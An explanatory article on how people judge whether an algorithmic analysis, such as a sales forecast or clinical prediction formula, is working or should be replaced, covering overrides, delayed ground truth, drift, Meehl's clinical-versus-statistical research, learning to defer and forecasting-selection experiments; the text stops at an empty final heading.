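# Human judgement of whether an algorithmic analysis is working or should be replaced

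## What it means to judge whether an analysis is working

An algorithmic analysis is a fixed series of steps that a computer applies to data to produce a result someone intends to use, such as a forecast of next month's sales or the probability that a brain scan shows a bleed. The steps produce a result even when they don't suit the question, so someone has to decide whether to accept the result, set it aside, or replace the method. Forecasters, psychologists, statisticians and engineers have studied this judgement, largely in separate literatures, and the European Union's AI Act now requires a form of it for high-risk systems.

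People often don't ask whether an analysis works. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) opens by stating that "deployed AI systems often do not work", and criticises scholars and policymakers for asking whether a system is ethical without first asking whether it gives any benefit. Part of the trouble is that "does it work?" is several questions, which come up at different times, and different people usually have to answer them.

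### Three decisions about one sales forecast

A company that makes garden chairs might forecast its sales every month. An analyst must first choose a model. In late February, a planner must decide whether to accept the model's forecast for March. After six months of large errors, a manager must decide whether to keep the model.

A company like this chooses among a few models. *Judgmental selection of forecasting models* (Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues, 2018) used four versions of exponential smoothing, a family of simple models that extend a series from its own past and give recent months more weight. The four differ only in whether they include a trend, a seasonal pattern, both or neither. Software can choose among them unaided, usually with a score such as Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which combines how closely a model fits past data with a penalty for every extra parameter.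 On 1,428 monthly series from a forecasting competition, selecting by AIC identified the model that went on to forecast best in 36% of cases, compared with about 25% expected from choosing at random.

The AIC uses in-sample data, meaning the months that the analyst used to fit the model. A fairer comparison is to hold some months back, fit the models on the rest, and see which one comes closest on the held-back months. But out-of-sample data are data that nobody used to build or choose the method, so the held-back months no longer qualify once the analyst has used them to pick a model. That model's score on those months probably overstates its accuracy, and a clean test requires later months. With either approach, no algorithm can score a forecast before the actual sales exist. A person looking at the graph can at least ask whether the forecast for next year looks plausible for the company,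 which is one reason to think that human choice could add something.

The model forecasts 1,000 chairs for March, but the planner has heard that a large retailer moved its spring promotion to April, so she changes the figure to 700. An override like this is a person's decision to set aside an algorithm's output in one case. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, adjusting a statistical forecast is the most common use of judgement in forecasting practice. Even the best model anyone could have chosen may lack a decisive fact, which psychologists call a "broken-leg case", after an example of Paul Meehl's. The planner can therefore be right to override the March forecast and still keep using the model.

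The manager's decision after the bad half-year covers a whole class of cases. He might keep the model, restrict it to products with steady sales, or drop it. Restricting and dropping are both forms of method replacement, a decision to stop using a method or limit its use for a whole class of cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes two layers of oversight for AI systems, a real-time layer, where people correct single outputs, and a systemic layer, where people retrain or redesign the system. In its hospital example, a radiologist overrides a wrong reading for one patient, while a governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups and a clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions. The radiologist works from the scan in front of her and cannot see the pattern across many scans that is available to the committee.

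Treating these decisions as one leads to two kinds of mistake. A manager may discard a sound model after one bad month. Or a planner may correct a broken model's output every month, so that the published forecast looks tolerable and senior managers never learn that the model has failed. The second mistake is easy to make where companies keep poor records, and *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) lists undocumented changes among the known faults of manual adjustment. If the company saves only the final figure, nobody can later separate the model's error from the planner's.

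### Three senses of "working"

In the narrowest sense, a method works if it runs as specified. For a forecast of chair sales, this means that the software takes in the right sales history, fits the model the analyst chose and produces the forecast that this model implies. An engineer can check this on the first day, before there are any new sales to compare with the forecast.

In a more demanding sense, a method is working if it beats a baseline out-of-sample. A baseline is the simpler or existing method that a new one must beat to be worth using. In forecasting, the usual baseline is the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed figure. For a seasonal product, the fairer baseline is the seasonal naive forecast. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple methods, illustrates it by using last January's figure as the forecast for next January.

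*FVA* (Gilliland 2013) shows why a forecast's error matters less than how it compares with the error of a naive forecast. Gilliland uses the mean absolute percentage error, which is the size of the gap between forecast and actual sales in each period, as a percentage of that period's actual sales, averaged over the periods. In his illustrative table, the naive forecast has an error of 50%, the statistical model 40%, and the final forecast, after managers have adjusted it, 42%. The model improves on the naive forecast by ten points, even though a 40% error sounds very bad, and the managers' adjustments make the forecast two points worse. Gilliland questions the point of a forecasting process that cannot beat the naive forecast. He worked for a vendor of forecasting software when he wrote this, though the arithmetic doesn't depend on that. He also warns that small differences may be due to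 chance and that averages can hide variation. At the consumer-goods company Newell Rubbermaid, the statistical forecast beat the naive one by five points on average but did considerably worse for many individual items.

The last sense is that the method answers the user's question. This is the hardest to check with a formula, because the question is in the user's head and the user may never have told the analyst what it is.

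The chair company's model can pass on one of these counts and fail on another, so an engineer who says it works and a factory manager who says it doesn't may both be right. Suppose the analyst picked the version with neither trend nor seasonality. It runs perfectly but forecasts the same figure for January and May, so copying last year's sales would be more accurate. Suppose he fixes this and the model now comfortably beats last year's figures one month ahead. The factory still has to order timber five months ahead. The standard way of fitting these models minimises the error one step ahead, and Petropoulos and colleagues point out that this can favour short-range performance at the expense of the longer horizon the analyst cares about.

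A model can also fail in a subtler way, by accurately predicting the wrong quantity. The company wants to know how many chairs customers will want, but its data record how many it sold. In months when the warehouse ran out, sales were lower than demand, so a model that predicts sales accurately will underestimate demand in those months.

A method can be useful despite being less accurate than an alternative. Gilliland describes a year that ends with a strong week of 1,000 units, followed by a week of 100. Under the no-change forecast, the supply chain would prepare for 1,000 units a week and then immediately scale back. No planner could operate like that, so he would rather use a smoother simple method, such as a moving average, even if it were slightly less accurate, because it would keep plans steadier.

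### Ground truth that comes late, or never

Ground truth is the correct answer used to score an output. The glossary entry *ground truth* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: humans at the heart of algorithms* notes that it may come from sensors or from people who label data by hand. For the chair company, it is the month's sales, which are known when the month closes. The analyst who chooses a model can test models on past months, whose sales are already known. In early April, the planner learns how accurate her March figure was. The manager is worse off because he needs a run of scored forecasts from the recent past, and recent forecasts are the least likely to have been scored.

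He fears drift, a change in the data or the world, such as a new competitor nearby, that makes a once accurate method less accurate. But bad luck can also produce a bad half-year, and six months of figures are too few to distinguish the two well. Suppose that a healthy model is more accurate than the baseline in 60% of months, and that the months are independent. It will still lose to the baseline in four or more months out of six about 18% of the time. If drift has cut its success rate to 40%, that chance rises to about 54%, roughly three times as high. A manager who had put the chance of drift at one in ten should now put it at about one in four. That increase justifies a closer look, but it is a poor reason to scrap the model. Real months are also less independent than this, since one wet spring can spoil several, so the bad run is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

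Judging the model takes longer if the forecasts that matter are the five-month ones for timber. To score six of them, one made at the start of each month from January to June, the manager has to wait until the end of November, and by then the model may have been wrong for most of a year.

Sales forecasting is one of the easier cases to judge. The interview study *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) quotes an engineer who had "no idea" how well models performed on live data because feedback always came at least two weeks late. *Learning to Match* (2018) gives examples from online travel booking, where a company learns whether a guest will write a review only after the stay, and never learns whether a shopper who didn't book would have made a special request. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that in clinical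 settings, a system's recommendation may change the outcome that was supposed to test it.

Something similar can happen with the chairs. The planner cuts the March figure from 1,000 to 700, the factory makes 700, and the company sells them all. Her override looks perfect on paper, but nobody can tell from the sales figures whether customers would have bought the other 300.

Engineers have built substitutes for missing ground truth, but these tend to fail when they are most needed. One common technique estimates accuracy from the model's own stated confidence. If the model gives each of a hundred answers a 90% probability of being right, the estimate is that about ninety are right. This works only while the stated probabilities match real frequencies. They stop matching when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, which is the kind of drift the manager most needs to catch. The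 estimate then typically overstates performance, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026). Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, list detecting drift among the unsolved problems and describe best practice in the whole area as nascent.

Replacing an analysis also tends to prevent people from learning whether the replacement was right. If the company drops the model and stops running it, nobody will find out whether it would have recovered. For sales, the company can easily avoid this by continuing to compute both the old model's forecast and the naive one in the background, then scoring both when the sales come in. A hospital can do this with a diagnostic tool only as long as someone establishes the right diagnosis by other means.

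### Trusting too long and giving up too soon

With evidence this thin, the decision depends a good deal on the habits of the person making it, and researchers have named two opposing ones. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. The formal definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a discussion of hiring software, covers errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine failed to flag it, and errors of commission, where they follow a wrong recommendation. A planner who passes an absurd March figure because the software produced it has made an error of commission.

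Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it errs less than the alternative. The term comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, who found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that others cite the 2015 paper as if it were about how often people use algorithms in general, when it concerns the effect of seeing one fail. People who watch an analysis perform badly for six months are in that situation. Petropoulos and colleagues describe where this can lead in companies: after some poor automatic choices, users come to override the software's selection entirely or invent their own correction rules, so that the company more or less replaces its method without anyone deciding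 to.

The decision alone doesn't show whether either label applies. A manager who drops the model after six bad months shows algorithm aversion only if what he uses instead is worse, and checking this requires the same ground truth he had too little of when he made the decision.

### What different kinds of evidence can measure

Theory can establish the conditions under which a person could improve on a method, but not how often those conditions hold. Experimenters know the ground truth and withhold it from participants, so they can measure exactly how well people choose, override or notice errors, though participants usually lack the stakes and private knowledge of a real job. Work records show the effects of real overrides. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 company forecasts and compared the figures before and after planners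 changed them. Such records lack experimental control, which makes cause and effect harder to establish, according to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024). Case histories follow a single replacement over months or years, but people write them up mostly when something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate rates. Rules and audits show who had the duty and power to step in and whether they followed the procedure, but not whether they were right.

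## When human judgement can improve on a method, in theory

A person can improve on a method by knowing something relevant that the method doesn't take into account, or by weighing the same facts better than the method. Hardly anyone denies that people sometimes have extra knowledge, but how often it helps has long been disputed. Seventy years of comparisons provide strong evidence against the idea that people weigh the same facts better.

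### The broken leg

The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a person knowing a relevant fact that a method leaves out. It appears in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, his 1954 book on whether clinicians or formulas predict behaviour better. An actuarial table, which records how often something happened in similar past cases, gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday. Anyone who knows that he has a broken leg this Friday should put the chance close to zero.

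The table omits broken legs because they are rare. Adding every fact that might matter wouldn't fix this, since ten yes/no facts already divide people into 1,024 groups (Grove and Meehl, 1996), and many of those groups would be too small to give a reliable rate. Grove and Meehl's paper, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, is a long defence of formulas, but they take broken legs seriously. They point out that many different rare facts may together affect a sizable share of cases. If fifty such facts each occurred independently in one case out of 500, nearly one case in ten would have at least one of them.

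The retailer's postponed promotion, which led the chair company's planner to cut her March forecast, is one such fact. She can use it well without being a better forecaster than the model, as long as she knows that the promotion has moved and roughly how that affects sales.

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, quotes the passage in which Meehl grants that a clinician may notice an unusual pattern that the statistical techniques of the day would miss. But Meehl didn't conclude that clinicians should override a table whenever a case seems special to them. He adds that once the clinician has made a definite guess, "we can check up on him actuarially". He would presumably let the planner change the March figure, but he would also want somebody to count how often her changes turn out right.

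### What past data leave open

Broken legs concern single cases. The analyst who chooses a model for the whole product line has a different problem, because he relies on the past whether he uses the AIC or held-back months. Rules that pick a model from features of the series, such as its length, trend and randomness, also rely on the past, and forecasters have never agreed on a standard set. Going from a good description of the past to a good forecast therefore takes what Petropoulos and colleagues call a "leap of faith".

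Suppose the chair company's sales have grown by 5% a year for six years because a developer has been building houses nearby. A model that continues the trend and one that lets it level off might fit those six years almost equally well, but their forecasts for three years ahead could differ by more than 10%. The sales history doesn't show which model to use, but someone who knows that the developer has sold its last plot might have good reason to choose the one that levels off.

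The no-free-lunch theorems put this difficulty in its most general form. David Wolpert proved the relevant version in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). As an example, a company might have ten kinds of customer, each of which either buys or doesn't, and have seen what seven of them do. There are eight possible patterns for the other three. If all eight are equally likely, any set of predictions for those three will get 1.5 of them right on average. This holds for a careful statistical model, a coin toss, and a rule that always predicts the opposite of the careful model.

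Wolpert's result also covers methods for choosing between methods. Cross-validation repeatedly holds back part of the data, fits each model on the rest, and picks the model with the best score on the held-back parts. Averaged over all possible patterns, this does no better on unseen cases than picking the model with the worst score.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The score counts only cases that differ from every case in the data, so memorizing the seven known customers doesn't improve a method's score. The score also has to treat errors evenly, for instance by counting right and wrong answers. Most importantly, the theorem gives every possible pattern equal weight, including the vast majority in which past events have no bearing on future ones. But real sales in December tend to resemble those of the previous December, so a seasonal model is better than its opposite, and cross-validation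 usually helps.

The theorem applies to human judgement too, so it gives no reason to prefer it. A person who looks at seven customers and guesses the other three is also turning data into predictions, so under Wolpert's assumptions she too averages 1.5. But the theorem does imply that any preference between methods rests on some assumption about the world that the data alone can't justify. A person has grounds for such an assumption if she knows about the housing development, but has little basis for one if she merely finds the trend line convincing.

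### The case for the formula

Meehl's 1954 comparison concerned a narrow task, in which a clinician and a formula use the same information about a person to predict which of a few outcomes will occur. About 20 studies of this kind existed by then. Meehl had credited one of them to the clinicians, but Grove and Meehl later corrected its scoring. With that correction, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in every study.

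Grove and Meehl counted the results of 136 studies of health and human behaviour that compared clinicians with a formula, on questions from medical diagnosis to parole violation. They counted one side as ahead if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The formula was ahead in 64 studies, the clinicians were ahead in 8, and the other 64 were roughly level. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and never had less. Experience and years of training made little difference. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find particular areas in which clinicians do well, but the eight studies in which clinicians were ahead had nothing obvious in common.

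Even a lot of extra information can fail to improve people's predictions. In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after interviewing each student and reading their test scores, school records and questionnaires. An equation with two inputs, an aptitude score and the school record, predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did and men's grades better.

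Clinicians still supplied judgements that the formulas needed. A 1941 study used a scale that combined 30 clinical ratings to predict how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy. Some of the ratings were highly impressionistic, such as whether a psychiatrist considered the patient's character more anal or more oral. The scale was better at combining the ratings than the psychiatric staff were. For the 56 patients who went into remission, it had made the right prediction in 90% of cases, compared with 52% for the staff.

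Recht argues that the contest is over almost by definition once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average. Take all the people who have the same recorded data *x*, and let *q* be the fraction of them for whom the outcome occurs. Someone who has only *x* to go on has no reason to treat two of these people differently, so all of them should get the same prediction *p*. If *S*(*p*, 1) is the score for that prediction when the outcome occurs and *S*(*p*, 0) the score when it doesn't, the group's average score is

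*q* · *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) · *S*(*p*, 0).

The best *p* depends only on *q* and the scoring rule. The average for the whole population is the average over these groups, weighted by their size, so a clerk could apply the best possible policy from a table.

For example, suppose 100 patients have identical records and 70 of them will recover. If the score is the number of correct answers, the best policy is to predict recovery for all of them, which gives 70 correct. A clinician who tries to pick out the 30 who won't recover, using only the record, will be right about 49 of the 70 she expects to recover and 9 of the other 30, or 58 in all. If the score is instead the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, the best policy is to state 70% for everybody.

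The clinician can predict better than the table only by using information that isn't in the record, so the argument doesn't rule out exceptions like the broken leg. The argument also assumes that the past rate still holds. Recht considers this assumption the most worrying weakness of statistical rules in practice. He writes that technology companies retrain their systems constantly, whereas medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades although they stop working within years. Somebody also has to choose the scoring rule and the list of possible outcomes before anyone can calculate the best policy.

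Grove and Meehl, who defend formulas, address clinicians who suspect that a formula from elsewhere won't suit their own patients. They argue that if it was 20% more accurate than clinicians in several studies, it could lose 10% in the new setting and still be more accurate. They also cite work by the psychologist Robyn Dawes and others showing that formulas with equal or even randomly scrambled weights do remarkably well, so a formula doesn't need perfect tuning. For clinicians who remain unsure, Grove and Meehl recommend having a trainee or a clerk tally hits and misses over a few hundred cases, and building a new formula locally if the old one does badly. This is a good argument against dropping a method on a hunch, but it offers less protection against a sudden change, because a few hundred cases may take years to accumulate.

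Averages seem relevant to predictions about a single patient, though another old objection holds that they aren't. Grove and Meehl ask the objector to imagine playing Russian roulette once, with a choice between a revolver that has one live round in six chambers and a revolver that has five. Anyone would consider the odds, even though the game is played only once. This argument doesn't address Recht's concern that a doctor or a judge may consider benefits to the person that the score leaves out.

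Extra knowledge often fails to help. In their 1989 review *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to decide when to override the method find too many exceptions, so their harmful changes outnumber the helpful ones. Grove and Meehl explain why the original example is misleadingly persuasive. Anybody can verify that a leg is in a cast, and everybody agrees on how that affects a trip to the cinema. When a parole board member feels that a prisoner has reformed, both the fact and its effect are doubtful. The planner's promotion falls between these two cases. An email from the retailer can confirm that the promotion has moved, and March sales will very likely be lower as a result, but the size of her cut, 300 chairs, is a guess.

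### When an override pays

Counting shows whether people see too many exceptions. In an invented example, a person and a model separately judge the same 100 yes/no cases, and the right answers later become known.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 58 | 12 |
| **Person wrong** | 22 | 8 |

The model is right in 80 cases and the person in 70. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, give names to the two kinds of case in which only one of them is right. The opportunity is the share of cases in which the person is right and the model is wrong, here 12%. The risk is the share in which the person is wrong and the model is right, here 22%. If *H* = 1 means that the person is right and *A* = 1 that the model is right, then

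opportunity = Pr(*H* = 1, *A* = 0) and risk = Pr(*H* = 0, *A* = 1).

Someone who always knew whether to believe the model or the person would be right in 80 + 12 = 92 cases. Perfect selection therefore improves on the model by the opportunity and on the person by the risk, so its gain over the better of the two is the smaller of these numbers. An opportunity of 12% is plausible, since Shi and colleagues measured about 13% when people and AI models judged the same safety-related questions.

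The accuracy of a person and a model doesn't determine how much the person could improve on the model. If the person is right in 70% of cases and the model in 80%, the person could correct the model in anywhere from 0 to 20% of cases, depending on how many of their mistakes coincide. So the person may still be useful even if a manager has shown that the model is better on average.

The person can't tell which cell of the table a case belongs to, only whether she and the model disagree, which they do in 12 + 22 = 34 cases. If she overrides the model in all of these, her answers replace the model's and the total falls to 70. If she overrides it in only ten and is right in seven, the total rises to 80 + 7 − 3 = 84.

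With yes/no answers, each correct override adds one right answer and each incorrect override removes one. If she makes *k* overrides and a fraction *c* of them are correct, the total changes by

*kc* − *k*(1 − *c*) = *k*(2*c* − 1),

which is positive only if more than half of the overrides are correct. Her accuracy over all 100 cases doesn't enter into it. A person who is right 70% of the time may be right in a small minority of her disagreements with the model. In this example she is right in 12 out of 34, or about 35%.

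Grove and Meehl use the same arithmetic to argue against the clinicians. If clinicians were usually right when they departed from a formula, they would be more accurate than the formula overall, and the studies show that they aren't. But Grove and Meehl also see a gap in this argument, because many disagreements involve no special fact and arise only because the clinician has weighed the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. Inconsistency alone makes judgements much less accurate. Lewis Goldberg found that a formula fitted to clinicians' own past judgements often predicts better than they do, since it applies the same weights every time.

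A few good overrides can easily go unnoticed among disagreements like these. In the example, the person is right in seven of her ten deliberate overrides, and would have been right in only five of the other 24 disagreements. Her overall record against the model is poor, at 12 out of 34, but the ten overrides are still worth making. Grove and Meehl advise setting a high threshold for overriding a formula. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether clear-cut exceptions improve accuracy.

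Overrides must be right more than half the time to help when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose instead that missing a bleed on a brain scan is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm. To do good on balance, a radiologist who changes the model's "no bleed" to "bleed" must be right more than one time in ten, and one who changes "bleed" to "no bleed" must be right more than nine times in ten. With three or more possible answers, an override may replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves the number of errors unchanged, so the correct overrides need only outnumber those that replace a right answer with a wrong one. In a sales forecast, the size of each error also matters, so one large correction can make up for several small mistakes.

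### Noticing that a good method has got worse

Replacing a method at the right time requires somebody to notice that it has deteriorated, and companies often give this job to the people who work alongside it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the control of industrial plants, described why this is odd in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). A company installs an automatic controller because it runs the plant better than the operator does, then asks the operator to check that the controller is working well. If the operator's judgement wasn't good enough to run the plant, it is hard to see why anyone should prefer it when the two disagree.

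Bainbridge also had practical objections. Even a motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Requiring operators to keep a log is a poor remedy, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators who seldom run the plant by hand also lose the skill needed to recognise that something is wrong.

Part of her objection fails because, as the table of 100 cases shows, a less accurate person can still catch errors that he wouldn't make himself. How soon he can recognise a decline depends heavily on whether he ever learns the right answers.

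Suppose a model is right in 90% of yes/no cases until drift reduces its accuracy to 60%. A supervisor who learns the correct answer to every case raises an alarm whenever the model makes three or more errors in a batch of ten. This rule works fairly well for so few cases, since it gives a false alarm in about 7% of batches before the drift and detects the decline in about 83% of batches afterwards.

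Now suppose that nobody tells him the right answers. He judges each case himself, is right 80% of the time, and makes his errors independently of the model's. All he can count is disagreements, and with yes/no answers these occur whenever exactly one of the two is wrong:

- before the decline, 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26% of cases
- after the decline, 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44% of cases

The model's error rate has quadrupled, but the disagreements have less than doubled. If he still raises the alarm at three disagreements in ten cases, he will raise it about half the time for a model that hasn't declined. Waiting for five disagreements cuts false alarms to about 9%, but he then catches the decline in only 47% of batches. To do as well as he did with feedback, he needs around 40 cases instead of ten.

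The supervisor also can't tell from a rise in disagreements whether he or the model has got worse. If the model were still right 90% of the time and his own accuracy had slipped from 80% to 57.5%, they would disagree in the same 44% of cases. This is a real possibility, given Bainbridge's point about fading skills. The assumption of independent errors is also optimistic. If a new kind of case misleads both the supervisor and the model, they may keep agreeing while both are wrong, and disagreements may not rise at all.

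The decline also changes how he should handle individual cases. Before the decline, the model is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements (69%), so he should accept its answer unless he has a special reason not to. After the decline, he is right in 32 of every 44 disagreements (73%), so he should override the model by default. If he hasn't noticed the decline, he will keep deferring to the model when they disagree, even though he is now usually right.

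### Automating the choice

If choosing between methods is itself a prediction problem, then Meehl's argument is a reason to leave that choice to a formula too. Cross-validation already does this for statistical models. With sales data, the analyst fits each model to the months up to some date, scores its forecasts for the months that follow, then moves the date forward and repeats. Using many dates makes the scores depend less on any one period. The same procedure can score any process that produces forecasts, including a planner's judgement if the company has kept her past forecasts. It needs a long enough sales history, which a product with a short life may not have.

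Combining forecasts avoids having to choose one. If one forecast is too high and another too low, their errors partly cancel in the average. Petropoulos and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch, in which giving a model and human judgement equal weight beat using either alone. But somebody still has to decide which forecasts to include. Averaging also works badly in a broken-leg case. If the planner's forecast of 700 chairs for March is right because the promotion has moved, averaging it with the model's 1,000 gives 850, which leaves half of the model's error.

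Learning to defer goes further by training a model to recognise the cases it should hand to a person. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed it under that name in 2018. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published a version that works as follows.

1. The developers collect past cases. For each they need the recorded data *x*, the right answer *y*, and the answer that the person gave.
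2. They build a model that can choose any of the possible answers or one extra option, which is to hand the case over. A wrong answer counts as one error. Handing over counts as one error if the person got the case wrong.
3. They train the model on these cases. Counting errors directly gives the training procedure little guidance, because a small adjustment to the model usually leaves the count unchanged. The developers therefore minimise a smoother penalty. If *g* is the probability that the model assigns to an option, the penalty for a case is −log *g*(*y*), plus −log *g*(hand over) if the person got that case right. Training thus pushes the model towards the right answer in every case, and also towards handing over the cases that the person can handle.
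4. For a new case, the model takes the option with the highest probability. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this means handing the case over whenever the person's chance of being right, given *x*, is higher than the chance that the model's own best answer is right.

In the example of 100 cases, suppose the recorded data separate 70 routine cases from 30 unusual ones. The model is right in 63 of the routine cases and the person in 48. In the unusual cases, the model is right in 17 and the person in 22. Giving the unusual cases to the person produces 63 + 22 = 85 right answers, which is more than the model's 80 but well below 92. If the recorded data gave no indication of where the person does better, the model would decide every case and the total would stay at 80.

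Finding such hints is difficult in practice. Shi and colleagues tested simpler ways of routing cases between people and AI models, such as using the human answer whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold fitted on earlier cases. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–model pairing, routing scored on average 0.3 percentage points lower than using either the human or the model, whichever was better, for every case. Even that figure favours routing, because for each combination they used the result of whichever routing rule did best on the test cases. The confidence scores were a large part of the problem. Given a right and a wrong answer from Anthropic's model Sonnet, the model's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time (chance would give 50%). Routers trained on records of when the human and the model had each been right, which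 is closer to learning to defer, brought inconsistent gains.

Routers may well improve, but someone would still have to judge them from outside. A router learns from correct answers, which may be late or missing, as they are for the company's five-month timber forecasts. It also learns the strengths of particular people at a particular time. A new planner will make different mistakes, and the current planner may too if she starts seeing the model's answer before giving her own. Shi and colleagues therefore want future work on deferral to account for how assistance changes human performance.

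Drift can ruin a router just as it ruins the model. The company could build an alarm to monitor the router, but someone would then have to notice if the alarm stopped working properly, a problem Bainbridge raised about automatic alarms in industrial plants. Where outcomes arrive in time, the company can avoid this problem by using Grove and Meehl's tally of hits and misses, though a person still has to decide how many misses are too many, preferably before the counting starts.

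Even a router that has worked well for years would have trouble with the March forecast, because it relies on recorded data and the company's database has no field for a retailer's change of plan. The router would treat the month as an ordinary March and use the model's forecast, unless somebody who had heard about the promotion stepped in.

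## Experiments on choosing between methods

Forecasting software often lets people choose the model, but nobody seems to have tested how well they choose until Petropoulos and colleagues published an experiment in 2018. They asked people to choose between four versions of exponential smoothing, as the chair company's analyst has to, and compared the results with automatic selection by the AIC. Psychologists had already studied a related choice, between a model and a person's own judgement.

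### Picking one model out of four

Of the 693 people who finished the task, most were students and 90 were practitioners from industries such as consulting, banking and retail. Each participant worked through 32 monthly series from a forecasting competition. The models used five years of each series, and the researchers held back a sixth year to score the forecasts. The 20 best performers would win £50 each.

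The researchers split participants at random into two groups. One group saw a list of the four models, could click on each to see its forecasts on a graph, and picked one. The other group ticked one box if they saw a trend and another if they saw a seasonal pattern, and the software selected the matching model and drew its forecasts.

People who ticked boxes chose better models than people who picked from the list. Each choice earned points for how well the model ranked among the four, and the average box-ticker scored as well as someone at the 75th percentile of the other group. Petropoulos and colleagues had expected this, because earlier studies found that people judge better when they divide a task into smaller ones. It is easier to judge whether sales rise every spring than which of four lines will turn out closest. The box-tickers also got additional graphs for spotting trends and seasons,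 with instructions for using them, which could also have improved their choices. The researchers left the cause to later work.

Practitioners did about as well as students, and were significantly better only on one error measure in the box-ticking group. In some rounds, participants also saw how closely each model fitted the past data, or its AIC score, but this barely changed the results. In a statistical analysis of one error measure, differences between series accounted for about 82% of the variation and differences between participants for less than 1%.

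### How people compared with the AIC

People picked the best model less often than the AIC did, but they also picked the worst one less often. For the participants who ticked boxes, the two effects roughly cancelled, so their average points score matched the AIC's. The ranking by forecast error depends on which error measure one uses.

| How the forecast was chosen | Percentage error | Scaled error |
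|---|---|---|
| One model, at random | 24.5% | 1.104 |
| One model, by the AIC | 24.6% | 0.971 |
| One model, picked from the list | 23.5% | 1.031 |
| One model, by ticking boxes | 23.3% | 0.982 |
| Average of all four models | 22.0% | 0.985 |
| Average of the AIC's two best models | 23.1% | 0.921 |
| Average of the AIC's choice and one person's | 22.9% | 0.930 |
| Weighted average from five box-tickers | 21.7% | 0.903 |

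Gilliland used the percentage error. The scaled error divides the average size of a forecast's errors by the naive forecast's average error on the past data of the same series. Lower is better for both.

Both groups of people beat the AIC on percentage error. On scaled error, people who picked from the list did about 6% worse than the AIC, and those who ticked boxes did about as well as the AIC.

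Choosing at random also did as well as the AIC on percentage error, which makes the win on that measure less impressive. This is probably partly because percentage error penalises high forecasts more than low ones. If the chair company forecasts 300 chairs and sells 100, the error is 200%, but if it forecasts 100 and sells 300, the error is only 67%, although both forecasts miss by 200 chairs. The AIC's forecasts were too high by 5.9% on average, compared with 1.5% for people who picked from the list and 2.5% for the box-tickers. On the scaled error, which treats high and low forecasts alike, the AIC was clearly better than chance, and people at best matched it.

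The AIC strongly favoured simple models. It selected a model with a trend for only 7 of the 32 series, though one of the two trend models forecast best for 14. People chose a trend about half the time, which is closer to that proportion, but they may not have chosen it for the right series.

Petropoulos and colleagues handpicked the series so that the AIC would find the best model in exactly half of them. They argue that this made the contest harder for people, since the AIC succeeds in only 36% of the competition's monthly series. That is a fair point, but 32 handpicked series are a weak basis for a general claim because series vary much more than people do, and adding participants wouldn't have fixed this. *Forecasting* cites Nigel Harvey's objection that the algorithm might have won with more varied series and models.

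The task was also easier than real model selection because participants chose from four respectable models that someone had already picked out. They couldn't reject all four as unsuited to the series. The chair company's analyst has that option, and might need it if his recorded sales couldn't exceed the warehouse's stock, as described earlier.

### Averaging the person's choice with the algorithm's

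A company can average the forecasts from the model a person selects and the model the AIC selects, rather than choosing between them. Averaging beat the AIC alone on percentage error in 99% of cases and on scaled error in 90%. It also limited the damage from people who chose badly. Among participants who ticked boxes, the highest individual scaled error fell from 1.196 to 1.0 after averaging.

The table shows that averaging the two models with the best AIC scores, with no person involved, worked about as well, so most of the gain may come from averaging two models rather than from the person's judgement.

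Experiments with groups give better evidence that human choices improve forecasts. Petropoulos and colleagues drew groups at random and counted each member's choice as a vote. If three of five people chose the seasonal model and two chose the model with both seasonality and a trend, the group's forecast gave the first model a weight of 60% and the second 40%. Groups of five almost always beat the AIC on all the error measures, and increasing the size beyond 20 brought no further gain. Using only the model with the most votes worked less well, though on average it still beat the AIC.

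The five-person groups also did better than the purely statistical averages in the table. The lead is small and again comes from 32 series, but it suggests that people noticed something useful that the AIC does not capture. Having five people work on each forecast is expensive, and a large retailer may need millions of forecasts. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest reserving groups for products that are both important and hard to forecast.

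### When an eye for patterns helps

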